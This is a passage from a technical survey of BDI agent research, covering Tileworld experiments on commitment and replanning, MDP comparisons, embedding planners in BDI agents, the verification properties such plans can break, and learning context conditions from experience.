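With a planning time of 4 and a dynamism of 20, the world takes 240 steps during the bold agent's trip and 800 during the cautious agent's. Given Schut and Wooldridge's hole lifetimes, more than three-quarters of holes would vanish before the cautious agent arrived, even if it set out the moment they appeared, while the bold agent would reach them all. If planning takes no time, both agents travel equally fast, and the cautious agent has the advantage of noticing changes on the way.

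A bold agent may walk to a hole that no longer exists, so Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that replanned in response to particular events. A bold agent that replanned only when its target vanished beat the more cautious agents at every rate of change they tried. The rest of the plan is worthless once the target has gone, so replanning then is almost always worth the time. The agent gets the main benefit of caution without stopping after every step.

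Replanning whenever a new hole appeared often did worse than ignoring change. Most new holes are no closer than the one the agent is already approaching, so it usually stops, plans and continues as before. In a fast world it may hardly move. With Schut and Wooldridge's settings, a new hole appears every 150 world steps on average, which is less than four agent steps at a dynamism of 40. An agent with a planning time of 4 would therefore typically see another hole before it had finished responding to the last one.

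These results suggest that it is better to choose the right events to respond to than the right interval between plans. They also suggest that an agent can score highly with a rule for reconsidering that is simple enough that an observer needs to watch only one hole to know when the agent will replan.

### Pollack's replication

The original Tileworld gave an agent little to deliberate about, since filling holes was its only kind of goal and any tile earned the same score. Pollack (1994), in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, used a richer version in which tiles and holes had shapes and the agent earned more points for matching them. The agent could carry several tiles at once, but this used more fuel, and it had to refuel at a filling station. It could also earn points by stockpiling tiles of particular shapes in certain places.

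Pollack controlled commitment by adjusting IRMA's filter instead of setting a fixed replanning interval. The least committed agent stopped to weigh every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan. Pollack ran 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination of 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change.

More committed agents tended to score higher. The table compares the most and least committed agents at five of the rates. A larger t means a larger gap between their average scores relative to the variation between trials.

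| Rate of change | t | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | p < 0.15 |
| 5 | 3.15 | p < 0.0025 |
| 20 | 7.00 | p < 0.0005 |
| 40 | 3.16 | p < 0.0005 |
| 60 | 0.71 | p < 0.25 |

The difference was statistically significant at every rate except the slowest and the fastest. In the slowest world, scores varied widely because an agent could sometimes complete every task. In the fastest, both agents failed nearly every task. Pollack described the difference as "not enormous" and found that beyond a certain point, making an agent more or less committed had no further effect.

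The benefit of commitment rose with the rate of change, reached a peak and then fell, but never became negative. Pollack attributes this pattern to two opposing effects. When the world changes slowly, the agent has few new options to ignore and plenty of time to consider them, so filtering saves little. As the world speeds up, there are more options and less time, so filtering saves more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so missing a good one is a greater loss.

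Pollack's least committed agent never overtook the most committed one, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agent caught up in some conditions. The two sets of results are compatible if caution helps only when reconsidering takes little time. Schut and Wooldridge's experiments support this explanation. Their cautious agent overtook the bold one at a dynamism of about 28 when planning took no time, but its performance fell more than any other agent's when planning took four steps.

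### Letting the agent decide when to deliberate

In all these experiments, the designer chose how committed the agent would be before it started. Schut and Wooldridge wanted the agent to choose this itself as conditions changed. *Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) defines an ideal agent as one that deliberates whenever this would change its intentions and never otherwise. An agent cannot know in advance whether deliberating will change its intentions, so Schut and Wooldridge had it estimate whether deliberating was worthwhile.

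They adapted a method by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated deliberation as one more action the agent could take. The agent has a default action, which here is the next step of its current plan. The value of deliberating, d, is

value(d) = benefit(d) − time cost(d)

The benefit of deliberating is the estimated utility of the action the agent would choose afterwards, minus that of the default action. The agent subtracts a penalty that depends on how long deliberation takes. If the result is positive, the agent deliberates. Otherwise, it takes the next step of its plan.

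For Tileworld, Schut and Wooldridge replaced these quantities with distances. The agent continues with its plan if

distance to target < avedist / newholes

where avedist is the average distance from the agent to all the squares on the grid, and newholes is an estimate of how many holes have appeared since it last deliberated. The more holes have appeared, the closer the nearest one is likely to be, so the right-hand side is a rough guess at how far the agent would have to go if it chose again. The agent does not check whether a hole has actually appeared. It calculates newholes from the average rate at which holes appear, which the designer supplies.

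On a 20 by 20 grid where the agent can move diagonally, the average distance to another cell is about 13 steps from a corner and 7 from the centre. Suppose the agent estimates that two new holes have appeared and its target is 5 steps away. It continues if it is in the corner, because 5 is less than 6.5 (13 divided by 2), but deliberates if it is in the centre, because 5 is more than 3.5 (7 divided by 2).

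Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold and a cautious one at dynamism levels from 1 to 80 and planning times of 0, 1, 2 and 4. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was more effective than either of the others at every level of dynamism. As planning time increased, its advantage over the bold agent almost disappeared.

Schut and Wooldridge argue that the adaptive agent was still better, because it made far fewer moves than the bold agent for a similar score. Making fewer moves would matter for a robot with a limited battery. But an agent cannot move while it is planning, so the adaptive agent may have moved less partly because it spent more time standing still. A robot's computer also uses power while it plans.

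The adaptive agent became less committed as planning time increased, although longer planning had favoured bold agents in the earlier experiments. Schut and Wooldridge argue that the agent should replan sooner because more can change while it plans. Their rule for Tileworld also omits the general formula's penalty for time. The agent therefore has no direct reason to deliberate less when deliberation takes longer, which may be why it lost most of its advantage.

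Cariani criticises the choice of quantities as somewhat arbitrary. Neither average distance nor the estimated number of new holes accounts for a hole's value or actual position, both of which should affect whether deliberation is worthwhile. Leaving out value did no harm in this experiment because every hole was worth 10 points. In a world with holes of different values, the agent might keep walking towards a small reward while a large one appeared beside it. Cariani also doubts that the agent is reasoning about its own reasoning in any strong sense, since it only compares two features of its surroundings.

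Schut and Wooldridge say that their method increases the agent's autonomy by moving the choice of commitment level from design time to run time. The increase is modest, because the designer still writes the formula and supplies the rate at which holes appear. The method also reduces predictability less than one might expect, because an observer who knows the formula, the agent's position and target, and when it last deliberated can calculate when it will deliberate next, even without seeing any new holes. The observer would need to see the grid to predict which hole the agent will then choose.

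### Planning where it costs least

Van Zee and Icard later described the same problem as a choice between acting on the current policy and computing a new one while the world changes. In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) went further by letting an agent learn this choice from experience, although they used neither BDI agents nor Tileworld. They trained a controller on 10,000 simulated problems of each type to decide when, where and for how long the agent should plan, then tested it on 1,000 new ones.

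In one type of problem, a robot crosses a radioactive area and receives radiation both while planning and while moving. Budd and colleagues describe an example in which the robot planned briefly at the start, moved to a square with little radiation and planned for longer there. It stopped to plan only once more on a route of 80 steps.

Budd and colleagues measured each method's excess cost, the amount by which its total cost exceeded that of an optimal route with no planning costs. In the radioactive area, a method that considered only the immediate benefit of more planning had 2.4 times the excess cost of the learned controller. Schut and Wooldridge's agent uses Russell and Wefald's method, which makes a similar short-sighted assumption. That assumption matters less in Tileworld, where planning takes equally long on every square. In the other type of problem, a racetrack where an obstacle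 might block the nearer finish line, a method using the best fixed ratio of planning to acting had 51% more excess cost than the learned controller.

The controller needs a representative set of training problems, and Budd and colleagues assume that the agent has a perfect model of its environment. The controller stores its rule for stopping to plan in a neural network, so an observer would have to run the network to work out the next pause, whereas comparing two numbers is enough for Schut and Wooldridge's agent.

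### Comparison with Markov decision processes

Experiments that compare bold, cautious and adaptive agents show which performs best, but not how far the best one is from optimal. In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons tried to measure that gap by treating Tileworld as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP specifies the states, the available actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

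Solving an MDP produces a policy, which gives the best action for every state. One method, value iteration, starts with a guess at the utility U of each state and repeatedly updates it:

U(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + β × Σ T(s, a, s′) × U(s′)]

Once the utilities converge, the best action in each state is the one that gives the maximum. The agent never has to decide whether to reconsider, because the policy already covers every change the model allows.

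The difficulty is the number of states. On an n by n grid, the agent can be on any of n² squares, and each square may or may not contain a hole. This gives n² × 2^(n²) states.

| Grid | States |
|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 4,608 |
| 4 × 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 × 5 | 838,860,800 |
| 7 × 7 | about 10¹⁶ |
| 10 × 10 | about 10³² |

The 20 by 20 grid in Schut and Wooldridge's experiments has about 10¹²³ states. Simari and Parsons put the limit for an exact solution at a 4 by 4 or 5 by 5 grid, so they simplified the problem for larger grids.

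One simplification let the agent consider only the nearest one, two or three holes. Considering only the nearest hole reduces a 7 by 7 grid to 7⁴ = 2,401 states, but the agent cannot tell when one of two equally close holes has several others beside it. A second simplification combined four overlapping 4 by 4 solutions into a 7 by 7 window that moves with the agent. Each smaller solution recommends an action, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

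Simari and Parsons compared these agents with Schut's adaptive BDI agent, running each 20 times at every rate of change. On the 7 by 7 grid, the MDP agent that considered three holes did best, beating the BDI agent even when the BDI agent's planning took no time. The BDI agent was therefore not optimal, but exactly how far it fell short is unknown because the MDP agent was also only an approximation.

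On the 20 by 20 grid, the order was reversed. A BDI agent with a planning time of 2 did far better than the MDP agents when the world changed slowly, and never did worse. At the highest rates of change, their scores were close, partly because holes vanished before any agent could reach them.

The comparison on the larger grid was uneven, because the BDI agent could see every hole while the moving-window agent could see only three squares in each direction. Simari and Parsons call their work preliminary and their approximations somewhat crude, so a better approximation might narrow the gap. Their results still support the claim that a simple rule applied to the whole problem can beat an optimal solution to a small part of it.

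An MDP policy is also predictable in a different way from a plan. Anyone with the complete policy and the current state can look up the agent's next action. But the policy does not commit the agent to reaching a particular hole, so an observer who cannot see the grid has less information for predicting the agent's actions than one who knows a bold agent's plan.

### Scores and predictability

None of these experiments measured how well an observer could predict the agent. Effectiveness depends only on points, and two agents with the same score may be very different to work alongside. Bratman argued that commitment to stable plans also helps people coordinate, but the scores omit this benefit because nobody else in these games relies on the agent going to a particular hole.

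Schut and Wooldridge's measure of commitment is the closest to predictability. If an agent carries out k steps of an n-step plan before replanning, its commitment is (k − 1) / (n − 1). This is 0 for a cautious agent and 1 for a bold one. An agent that replans after five steps of a nine-step plan has a commitment of 0.5.

But an agent can replan without changing its route. If no holes appear or vanish, a cautious agent can choose the same hole after every step and follow the same path as a bold one. Someone who saw its first plan could then predict every move, yet its commitment is 0 because commitment depends only on how often it reconsiders.

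Researchers could measure predictability directly with the same simulations. They could give an observer the agent's plan at the start of each trip, hide the holes from the observer, and record how many steps the agent took before leaving the predicted route. Hiding the holes matters because an observer who could see the whole grid and knew the agent's program could predict even a cautious agent's changes of direction. Plotting this number of steps against effectiveness would show how much predictability the agent loses for each gain in score.

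### Imperfect sensors and several goals

The bold agent that replanned when its target vanished relied on being able to see the target. A robot in a building usually cannot tell that a distant door has closed until it gets there. If the agent could not see that its target had vanished, it would keep walking just like one that ignored change. Schut and Wooldridge had varied how much the agent could see and how reliably its actions worked in earlier experiments, but they tested the adaptive agent only with a full view of the grid and fully reliable actions.

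Planning for one hole at a time also makes it unusually easy to change plans. An agent that switches holes loses the steps it has taken, but no later plans depended on the first hole. A delivery robot that changes its first stop may have to rearrange the rest of its round. Experiments with single-hole plans probably underestimate how much an agent loses by changing plans. They also leave out one reason to reconsider, that the same tasks might be better done in a different order.

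Parsons and colleagues simulated a robot with both complications. The robot, Milou, has moderately noisy sensors and has to collect potato crisps from rooms A and B and take them to a laboratory. A navigation system finds the routes and sends a BDI program two numbers from 0 to 1, one for how far Milou has achieved its current goal and one for how adequate its route is. The BDI program reconsiders when the first number rises or the second falls.

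Milou heads for room A but finds the main door closed. The only other route is through a cluttered corridor, and the adequacy score drops to 0.2. The BDI program switches to room B and leaves A for later. When Milou returns, the door is still closed and the score drops again. This time no other room is left to visit first, so the program keeps the goal and Milou takes the corridor.

Reconsidering was useful after the first warning but changed nothing after the second, which was much the same. Parsons and colleagues ran this example once and reported no scores, so it does not show how often such a rule would help. Milou also could not notice new opportunities, such as a door that had opened onto a shorter route, because the navigation system reported only on the robot's current goal.

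## Letting the agent build new plans while running

Reconsidering an intention helps only if the agent has another way to proceed. When no plan in the library applies, a standard BDI agent fails to achieve its goal, however often it deliberates. Since the late 1990s, researchers have tried to solve this problem by giving BDI agents a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from one situation to another.

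Meneguzzi and colleagues show that a BDI agent's data translate easily into a planning problem:

| BDI agent | Planning problem |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | Start state |
| Goal | Facts that must be true at the end |
| Available actions | Operators |
| New intention | The sequence the planner returns |

An operator describes an action by its preconditions, the facts it makes false and the facts it makes true. If the preconditions hold in state S, then

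new state = (S − facts made false) ∪ facts made true

A sequence of actions solves the problem if each action's preconditions hold when the agent reaches it and the goal is true at the end. Ordinary library plans do not need descriptions of actions' effects, because the agent performs an action and then learns the result from its sensors. Designers who want to use a planner usually have to add these descriptions.

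### A way round a closed door

*A Formal Approach to Embedding First-Principles Planning in BDI Agent Systems* (Xu, Bauters and colleagues, 2018) describes a household robot that is in the lounge and has to vacuum the hall. It has two plans for cleaning a room. One applies when the robot is already in the room, and the other when an open door leads straight there. Door 1 joins the lounge to the hall, but it slams shut, so neither plan applies. Door 2 leads from the lounge to the backyard, and door 3 from the backyard to the hall.

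Suppose that moving through a door requires the robot to be next to it and the door to be open, and changes only the robot's location. A simple planner would search forward from the robot's beliefs:

1. In the lounge, door 1 is shut, so the only possible move is through door 2 to the backyard.
2. From the backyard, door 2 leads back to the lounge. The search has already covered the lounge, so it drops this option.
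3. Door 3 leads from the backyard to the hall, which is the goal.

The planner returns two moves, and the robot adopts them as an intention. Once it reaches the hall, its first cleaning plan applies again. Xu and colleagues describe a prototype that passes such problems to an existing planner called Fast-Forward, but they report no measurements of its performance.

### Looking ahead among library plans

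A planner can simulate the library plans to help the agent choose between them, without inventing new ones. *Planning in BDI agents* (Meneguzzi and De Silva, 2013) gives the example of an agent that arranges a holiday. If it books the cheapest flight, it may land at a remote airport and spend so much on a taxi that it cannot afford a hotel. A standard agent discovers this only after paying for the flight.

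Sardina, de Silva and Padgham (2006), in *Hierarchical Planning in BDI Agent Programming Languages*, added look-ahead to the language Can, creating CanPlan. In outline, the agent does the following:

1. List the applicable plans for the goal.
2. Expand one of them into actions, choosing a library plan for each subgoal and updating a simulated copy of the beliefs after each action.
3. If a subgoal has no applicable plan in the simulation, go back and try a different choice.
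4. Adopt the first plan that expands completely, or fail the goal if none does.

The programmer marks where the agent should look ahead, and elsewhere the agent selects plans as usual. In CanPlan2, Sardina and Padgham keep these planning goals alongside ordinary and declarative goals.

Since the agent still uses only library plans, it cannot attempt anything that the library did not already allow, so a proof that it never performs some sequence of actions remains valid. However, a proof that it will eventually act may no longer hold, because the agent now does nothing if it finds no complete expansion, whereas a standard agent would have started and might have succeeded. CanPlan also assumes that every action succeeds, so its simulation does not account for the chance that a flight sells out. An observer has to repeat the search to predict which plan the agent will choose.

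Look-ahead is most useful when mistakes are serious or irreversible, or when acting takes much longer than simulating. Meneguzzi and De Silva describe Propice-plan, a system by Despouys and Ingrand that looks ahead whenever it has time. One of its applications was a blast furnace, where the agent sometimes had nothing to do for hours. If the simulation reaches a goal with no applicable plan, Propice-plan tries to make one applicable by inserting another library plan first. The designer wrote both plans but may never have intended the agent to run them together, so combining them goes slightly beyond what the library allowed.

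### Staying close to the developer's strategy

In *Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents*, Hübner, Burattini and colleagues (2025) try to gain the benefits of search while keeping the agent's behaviour close to what its developer wanted. Their agent crosses a grid and has a plan for moving in each of eight directions. It prefers the move that takes it nearest to its destination. This works on open ground, but at a wall the agent alternates between stepping right and left forever.

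To avoid this, the agent first runs a copy of itself in a simulator. The copy always follows the developer's preferences, so there is only one future to simulate, and the work grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the copy revisits a square, the agent searches for a detour using only moves the library offers. The search ends when it reaches a square from which the usual preferences lead to the destination.

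Hübner and colleagues compared searches that favour leaving the preferred route early, late or in between, with obstacles of three shapes:

| Obstacle | Detour | States visited in search | Moves made | Moves against preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight wall | Early | 8,414 | 15 | 7 |
| Straight wall | Middle | 6,415 | 15 | 4 |
| Straight wall | Late | 2,578 | 19 | 3 |
| U shape | Early | 3,489 | 23 | 3 |
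| U shape | Middle | 6,032 | 23 | 3 |
| U shape | Late | 6,890 | 26 | 3 |
| H shape | Early | 12,353 | 25 | 11 |
| H shape | Middle | 11,372 | 25 | 11 |
| H shape | Late | 11,053 | 28 | 11 |

Without look-ahead, the agent never reached its destination. When it could simulate but not search, it predicted after 10 simulated states that it would loop at the straight wall, and it did not set out.

The last column comes close to measuring predictability. At the straight wall, an observer who always expected the preferred move would be right for 16 of 19 moves with a late detour, but only 8 of 15 with an early one. The late detour makes the agent easier to anticipate but adds four moves. With the other two obstacles, it makes the route three moves longer without reducing the number of moves the observer would get wrong.

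The developer's knowledge can also shorten the search. When Hübner and colleagues removed the three northward moves from the library, the agent visited about 35% fewer states at the H-shaped obstacle. But the same restriction would trap an agent in a dead end whose only exit was to the north.

They also tested the agent in a grid where walls appeared and disappeared at random. In this version, the agent stops simulating when its prediction becomes too uncertain. With a required certainty of 90%, it found the shortest routes when the walls rarely changed. When a wall changed in about one cycle in ten, it crossed the grid in only 30% of episodes, because its searches often exceeded the limit of 13,000 states. Lowering the required certainty to about 30% worked better at this rate of change.

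A simpler agent, which moved at random whenever it foresaw a problem, always got across. Its routes were long when the walls changed slowly, but about as short as the searching agent's when the walls changed in more than about 40% of cycles. At that rate, searching brought little benefit because the walls had often moved by the time the agent reached them.

### Combining library plans into new ones

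An agent can also build a new plan from goals that its library already knows how to achieve. de Silva, Padgham and Sardina, in *HTN-Like Solutions for Classical Planning Problems*, call the result a hybrid plan, since it may contain both single actions and larger steps that the agent will expand later. As Meneguzzi and De Silva outline it, the method has four steps:

1. Summarise each library goal as an operator, working out its preconditions and effects from the plans beneath it.
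2. Give these operators to a planner.
3. Check that the agent can expand the result into actions, because the summaries leave out some details.
4. Remove unnecessary actions while keeping the steps as large as possible.

Suppose a Mars rover has to send back soil results from two sites. The planner might return four steps: drive to site A, do the soil experiment, drive to site B, do the soil experiment. These expand into 18 actions. Each experiment ends by opening a connection to the lander, sending the results and closing the connection. An improved plan breaks the experiments into smaller steps so that the rover can leave the connection open between the sites, which reduces the total to 16 actions.

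Both versions keep much of what the designer wrote. If the rover's usual plan for driving to site B fails, the rover can try another one from the library. The large steps also make the new plan easier to explain.

However, the shorter plan can violate a property that the library guaranteed. As long as the rover works on one task at a time, its original plans never have it drive with the connection open. The 18-action plan also avoids this, but the 16-action plan does not. De Silva and colleagues assume that an open connection uses negligible power. If that were wrong, the actions removed as unnecessary would have been saving battery power.

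Finding a plan that has no unnecessary actions and keeps its steps as large as possible takes a lot of computation, so De Silva and colleagues also define a method that needs less and improves only a single starting plan. They prove that a suitable result exists whenever the original planning problem has a solution.

### Planning from single actions

First-principles planning gives the agent the most freedom in choosing how to achieve its goals. Meneguzzi and colleagues used a planner called Graphplan to add it to X-BDI, an agent model that has no library of complete plans.

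Graphplan builds a graph in layers. The first layer contains the facts that are true now, the next contains the actions they allow, and the one after that contains the facts those actions could produce. It marks pairs that cannot occur together, such as one component being on two machines. When all the goal facts appear in the same layer without a conflict, Graphplan searches backwards for actions that produce them. If this fails, it adds more layers. Graphplan finds a plan if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none.

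X-BDI uses its planner, Graphplan, to choose goals as well as the actions to reach them. It collects the desires that are relevant and not yet satisfied, and gives Graphplan compatible sets of them. It then commits to the highest-priority set for which a plan exists. This can take many searches, since ten compatible desires form 1,023 possible sets.

Meneguzzi and colleagues tested the agent on a simulated production cell with four machines. When a component arrived that needed machines 1, 2 and 3, the agent sent it to machine 2, then 1, then 3, and afterwards planned its removal. If a second component arrived in the meantime, the agent produced an eight-step plan that handled both. The original X-BDI, which planned by a slower form of logical inference, could not solve this problem.

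The agent's desires didn't specify the order 2, 1, 3, so a designer would have had to run Graphplan to predict it. If the factory had to drill components before painting them, the designer would have needed to include that requirement in the action descriptions.

The production cell also shows how easily such a description can permit a bad plan. The only condition for removing a component is that it is on the exit belt, and removing it makes it "finished". A planner given the goal "finished" at the start could therefore return a two-step plan that moves an unprocessed component straight from the entrance belt to the exit belt and then removes it. X-BDI avoids this because its desire to finish a component becomes active only after all the processing.

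With first-principles planning, the designer still knows which actions the agent can perform and when it may consider them possible, but no longer controls how the agent combines them. Meneguzzi and De Silva also point out that plans from classical planners lack the alternatives that people write in case something goes wrong. If door 3 slams shut while the household robot is in the backyard, its two-move plan contains no other way into the hall.

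Xu and colleagues' language, Can(FPP), supports two ways of dealing with such changes. In offline planning, the agent produces a complete sequence of actions before it acts. In online planning, it produces one action, performs it and then plans again from its new beliefs. Online planning adapts faster, but an observer can learn only the next action from the planner. With offline planning, the observer can learn every step in advance, as long as nothing forces the agent to change the plan.

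According to Meneguzzi and De Silva, a robot system at the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS has a planner that divides a complete plan into actions for the robot and actions for a person, and the robot tells the person aloud what to do. Planning may make the robot easier to work with here than one that chooses each step as it goes.

### When the planner runs and what it costs

In AgentSpeak(PL), an extension of AgentSpeak by Meneguzzi and Luck, the programmer puts a fallback plan at the end of the library that calls a planner, so the agent uses the planner only when all other plans for a declarative goal have failed. This preserves ordinary behaviour well, because new plans appear only when the agent would otherwise have given up.

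Xu and colleagues object that a programmer cannot foresee every point at which the agent will need a planner. Their interpreter calls the planner automatically when a declarative goal is stuck. A programmer can also request planning directly or write a rule that triggers it when the agent acquires a certain belief. Automatic planning covers more unforeseen failures, but Meneguzzi and De Silva warn that it could require a great deal of computation. If the planner cannot achieve a subgoal, the goal above it may fail and trigger another search, and so on up the goal tree.

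Each search can also take a long time, and the agent may have to stop and wait for the result. Hübner and colleagues note that if their search took ten minutes, the agent would not respond to anything new in that time. They suggest running the search in parallel but have not built this.

Meneguzzi and De Silva describe an experiment by Dekker and de Silva that measured how planning time affected a team of 21 simulated agents, which had to pick up 100 objects on a 32 by 32 grid. The team generally finished fastest when the agents planned for only 50 search steps, the minimum tested. With so little planning, they behaved much like ordinary BDI agents. Planning for 500 steps became worthwhile when the agents could search faster. This agrees with the Tileworld results, where planning time largely determined whether reconsidering was worthwhile.

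In an earlier comparison, de Silva and Padgham found that in an unchanging environment, the running time of the BDI platform JACK grew in proportion to the size of the problem, while that of a hierarchical planner grew faster. They tested only one program of each kind. Meneguzzi and De Silva conclude that researchers still need to do a thorough study of when planning is worthwhile in real applications.

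### Storing plans for later

An agent can avoid repeating a search by saving the plan it finds. AgentSpeak(PL) adds the new plan to its library and works backwards through the plan's actions to derive its context condition. For the household robot, the last move requires the robot to be in the backyard and door 3 to be open. The first move takes the robot to the backyard, but requires it to be in the lounge and door 2 to be open. The stored plan's context condition therefore requires the robot to be in the lounge and doors 2 and 3 to be open.

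This condition holds whenever the plan will work, including when nobody would want the robot to use it. It does not require door 1 to be shut, so if the robot's selection rule favours the new plan, the robot may start going through the backyard every time, even when door 1 is open. Hübner and colleagues' agent could have a similar problem, because it stores a detour as the preferred plan for its goal and might keep taking it after the wall is gone.

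In *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching*, Rens and Moodley (2018) propose storing each generated plan with the situation it suits and the intentions it serves. However, the version they tested had no plan library, so their simulations do not show how much time storing plans would save.

Stored plans also make the agent harder to predict. Two robots with the same program can end up with different libraries, so an observer needs to know what each has experienced to predict what it will do. Every added plan gives the agent more combinations to try when a plan fails, which multiplies its possible behaviours. Meneguzzi and De Silva add that a growing library may slow the agent down and that new plans may interfere with the designer's. Xu and colleagues suggest developing a way to remove obsolete or incorrect plans.

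### Why an old proof does not cover a new plan

A generated plan can take the agent to a state the model checker never explored when checking the original program. With its two cleaning plans alone, the household robot enters a room only if it has the goal of cleaning that room. A checker could therefore prove that a robot asked to clean only the hall never goes into the backyard. The planner's route breaks this property on its first move, even though the planner works correctly and the designer supplied the action. If the backyard is muddy, the family may have been relying on that property without realising it.

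Restrictions in context conditions are especially easy to lose. Suppose a hospital robot's only plan for fetching a sedative requires a nurse's authorisation, but its pick-up action requires only that the object be within reach. A planner that builds plans from single actions will therefore not check for authorisation. AgentSpeak(PL) and Propice-plan reduce this risk by treating whole library plans as operators and their context conditions as preconditions. The planner can then reorder these plans, but each one keeps the context condition the designer gave it.

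Designers can also put the restriction in the action itself, so that picking up a sedative always requires authorisation. If the robot checks this precondition before every pick-up, the restriction applies to any plan the planner might produce. Designers can then prove some properties from the actions alone. But they have to know which restrictions matter, and each one may rule out a useful plan.

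Another option is to check each new plan before the agent adopts it. Hübner and colleagues define tests for rejecting a predicted future that misses a deadline, enters an undesirable state or returns to an earlier state, although their experiments used only the last test. The states in the household robot's plan are the lounge, backyard and hall. If the designer has listed the backyard as undesirable, the robot can reject the plan almost instantly, whereas rechecking the whole program could take hours. But the house has no other route, so the robot would have to ask for help or wait for door 1 to open.

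Checking a plan by itself does not show that it is safe alongside the agent's other intentions. The traffic controller's two plans, for example, were safe only when they ran separately. Xu and colleagues prove that, if neither other intentions nor the environment interfere, offline planning in their language succeeds exactly when the planner returns a sequence that the agent can carry out to reach its goal. To restore more of the original guarantee, the agent would have to check the new plan together with its current intentions, or finish the plan without interruption.

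A check can also repeat the planner's mistakes if both use the same action descriptions. Suppose there is a step up from the backyard to the hall, and the description of moving through a door omits that the robot cannot climb steps. The planner will suggest that route, and the check will approve it. The designer would need another source of information, such as a trial run or someone who knows the house, to find the error before the robot gets stuck outside.

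## Adding machine learning and language models

The household robot that gets stuck at the step outside the hall would get stuck there again the next day, because its planner would still use the same faulty description. A robot that learned from experience might detect that the route never works. Machine learning lets an agent derive part of its program from data, so it can correct some of the designer's mistakes, but the designer no longer knows exactly what that part contains.

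### Where learning enters the loop

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, a survey by Andrea Agiollo and Andrea Omicini, sorts 98 works by the part of the BDI loop in which they use learning. Of these, 62 use it for planning, including 51 that use it to generate plans. Eight use it for sensing and three for filtering which goals become intentions. None uses it to generate the options from which an agent chooses its goals.

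| Where learning enters | What the designer still fixes | What becomes harder to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The plans and their context conditions | Which beliefs the agent will form |
| Plan selection | The plan library | Which applicable plan the agent will prefer after some experience |
| Plan content | The actions the agent can perform | How the agent will combine them |
| Goals | The plans available for each goal | What the agent will try to achieve |

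Agiollo and Omicini suggest that researchers have avoided applying learning to goals because this part of the loop needs reliable checks, and learned models are hard to check. Their counts include agents that are not BDI programs but have parts that correspond to beliefs or plans. The counts show where researchers have applied learning, but not how many working BDI agents use it.

Machine learning changes the rest of the agent least when it is used for perception. Wei and Hindriks, for example, used a learned classifier to identify objects for a robot whose high-level program was written in GOAL. Proofs about the agent's choices can still hold, because the model checker tries every possible belief regardless of its source. But nobody can list all the images that would make a neural network output, say, a safe distance to the car in front. The survey warns that neural networks can also be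 overconfident, so a high confidence score is not enough reason to trust their output.

A learned model can also recommend actions while leaving the decision to the agent. Montagna and colleagues connected a Jason agent to such a model. The agent receives each recommendation as a belief, then decides whether to follow it or the knowledge that experts wrote into the program.

### Learning when a plan works

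A context condition is the designer's prediction of when a plan will work. *Enhancing the Adaptation of BDI Agents Using Learning Techniques* treats these conditions as coarse guesses that the agent can refine. Dhirendra Singh, Sebastian Sardina, Lin Padgham and colleagues developed this idea over several years.

Each time the agent runs a plan, it records the situation at the start and whether the plan succeeded. From these records it builds a decision tree for the plan, a series of questions about the situation that leads to an estimated chance of success. Suppose the agent that goes home by train, bicycle or bus has taken the bus 40 times. The designer had written "always true" as the condition for this plan, so the agent could take the bus in any weather. The bus got it home on 18 of 20 dry days but only 8 of 20 rainy ones, when the buses were often full. The tree would split the records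 by whether it was raining, and estimate a 90% chance of success on dry days and 40% on rainy ones.

The agent then picks a plan at random, favouring those with better estimates. If the estimated chance of success on a rainy day is 80% for the train and 40% for the bus, an agent that chooses in proportion to these estimates takes the train two times in three. It still takes the bus sometimes because it can learn about a plan only by running it.

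Subgoals make the records harder to interpret. If the train plan fails because the agent chose a broken ticket machine, the plan for buying tickets is at fault, but the agent also records a failure for the train plan. Airiau, Padgham and colleagues tested three responses in *Incorporating Learning in BDI Agent*. One learns all the trees at once from all the data. Another makes each plan wait until the trees for the plans below it have formed. Both use a tree only after many runs, 100 in this experiment. The third starts using trees after five to ten runs and chooses plans according to their estimated chance of success.

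The test program had 17 plans in a goal-plan tree four levels deep, and six yes-or-no facts described the world. Airiau and colleagues set every context condition to true, so the agent began with no information about when any plan would work. Six facts make 64 situations, so 100 runs of a plan give fewer than two records per situation on average. A decision tree can ignore facts that seem irrelevant, but with so few records it may ignore the wrong ones. Waiting for 100 runs before using the tree also leads to many avoidable failures, but using it after five may cause the agent to reject a good plan because of bad luck.

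A measure of confidence can reduce this problem. One simple way to use it is to pull uncertain estimates towards 0.5:

weight = 0.5 + c × (p − 0.5)

where p is the tree's estimate and c is the agent's confidence in it, from 0 to 1. If the agent has cycled in the rain once and failed, p is 0, and without the adjustment the agent would never try again. With a confidence of 0.2, the weight is 0.4, so it will. If many more attempts leave p at 0.1 and raise the confidence to 0.9, the weight falls to 0.14 and the agent will seldom cycle in the rain.

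*Extending BDI plan selection to incorporate learning from experience* (2010) applies the method to goals with parameters and plans that call themselves, where there may be too many situations to try them all. It also reports that naive learning sometimes fails.

Another difficulty is that the world may change after the agent has become confident. In *Integrating Learning into a BDI Agent for Environments with Changing Dynamics*, Singh, Sardina and colleagues introduced a confidence measure that lets the agent adjust how much it relies on what it has learned. In principle, the agent can relearn any number of times. They demonstrated the approach on an energy management controller and report that, unlike earlier proposals, it scales well to complex plan libraries.

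These changes don't affect the plan library or the limits it sets. But an observer now needs the agent's history to work out its preferences, and even then can only estimate how likely it is to choose each plan. The agent will also sometimes choose a plan it expects to fail, in order to learn. Such experiments are acceptable on a trip home, but not when a hospital robot is carrying blood.

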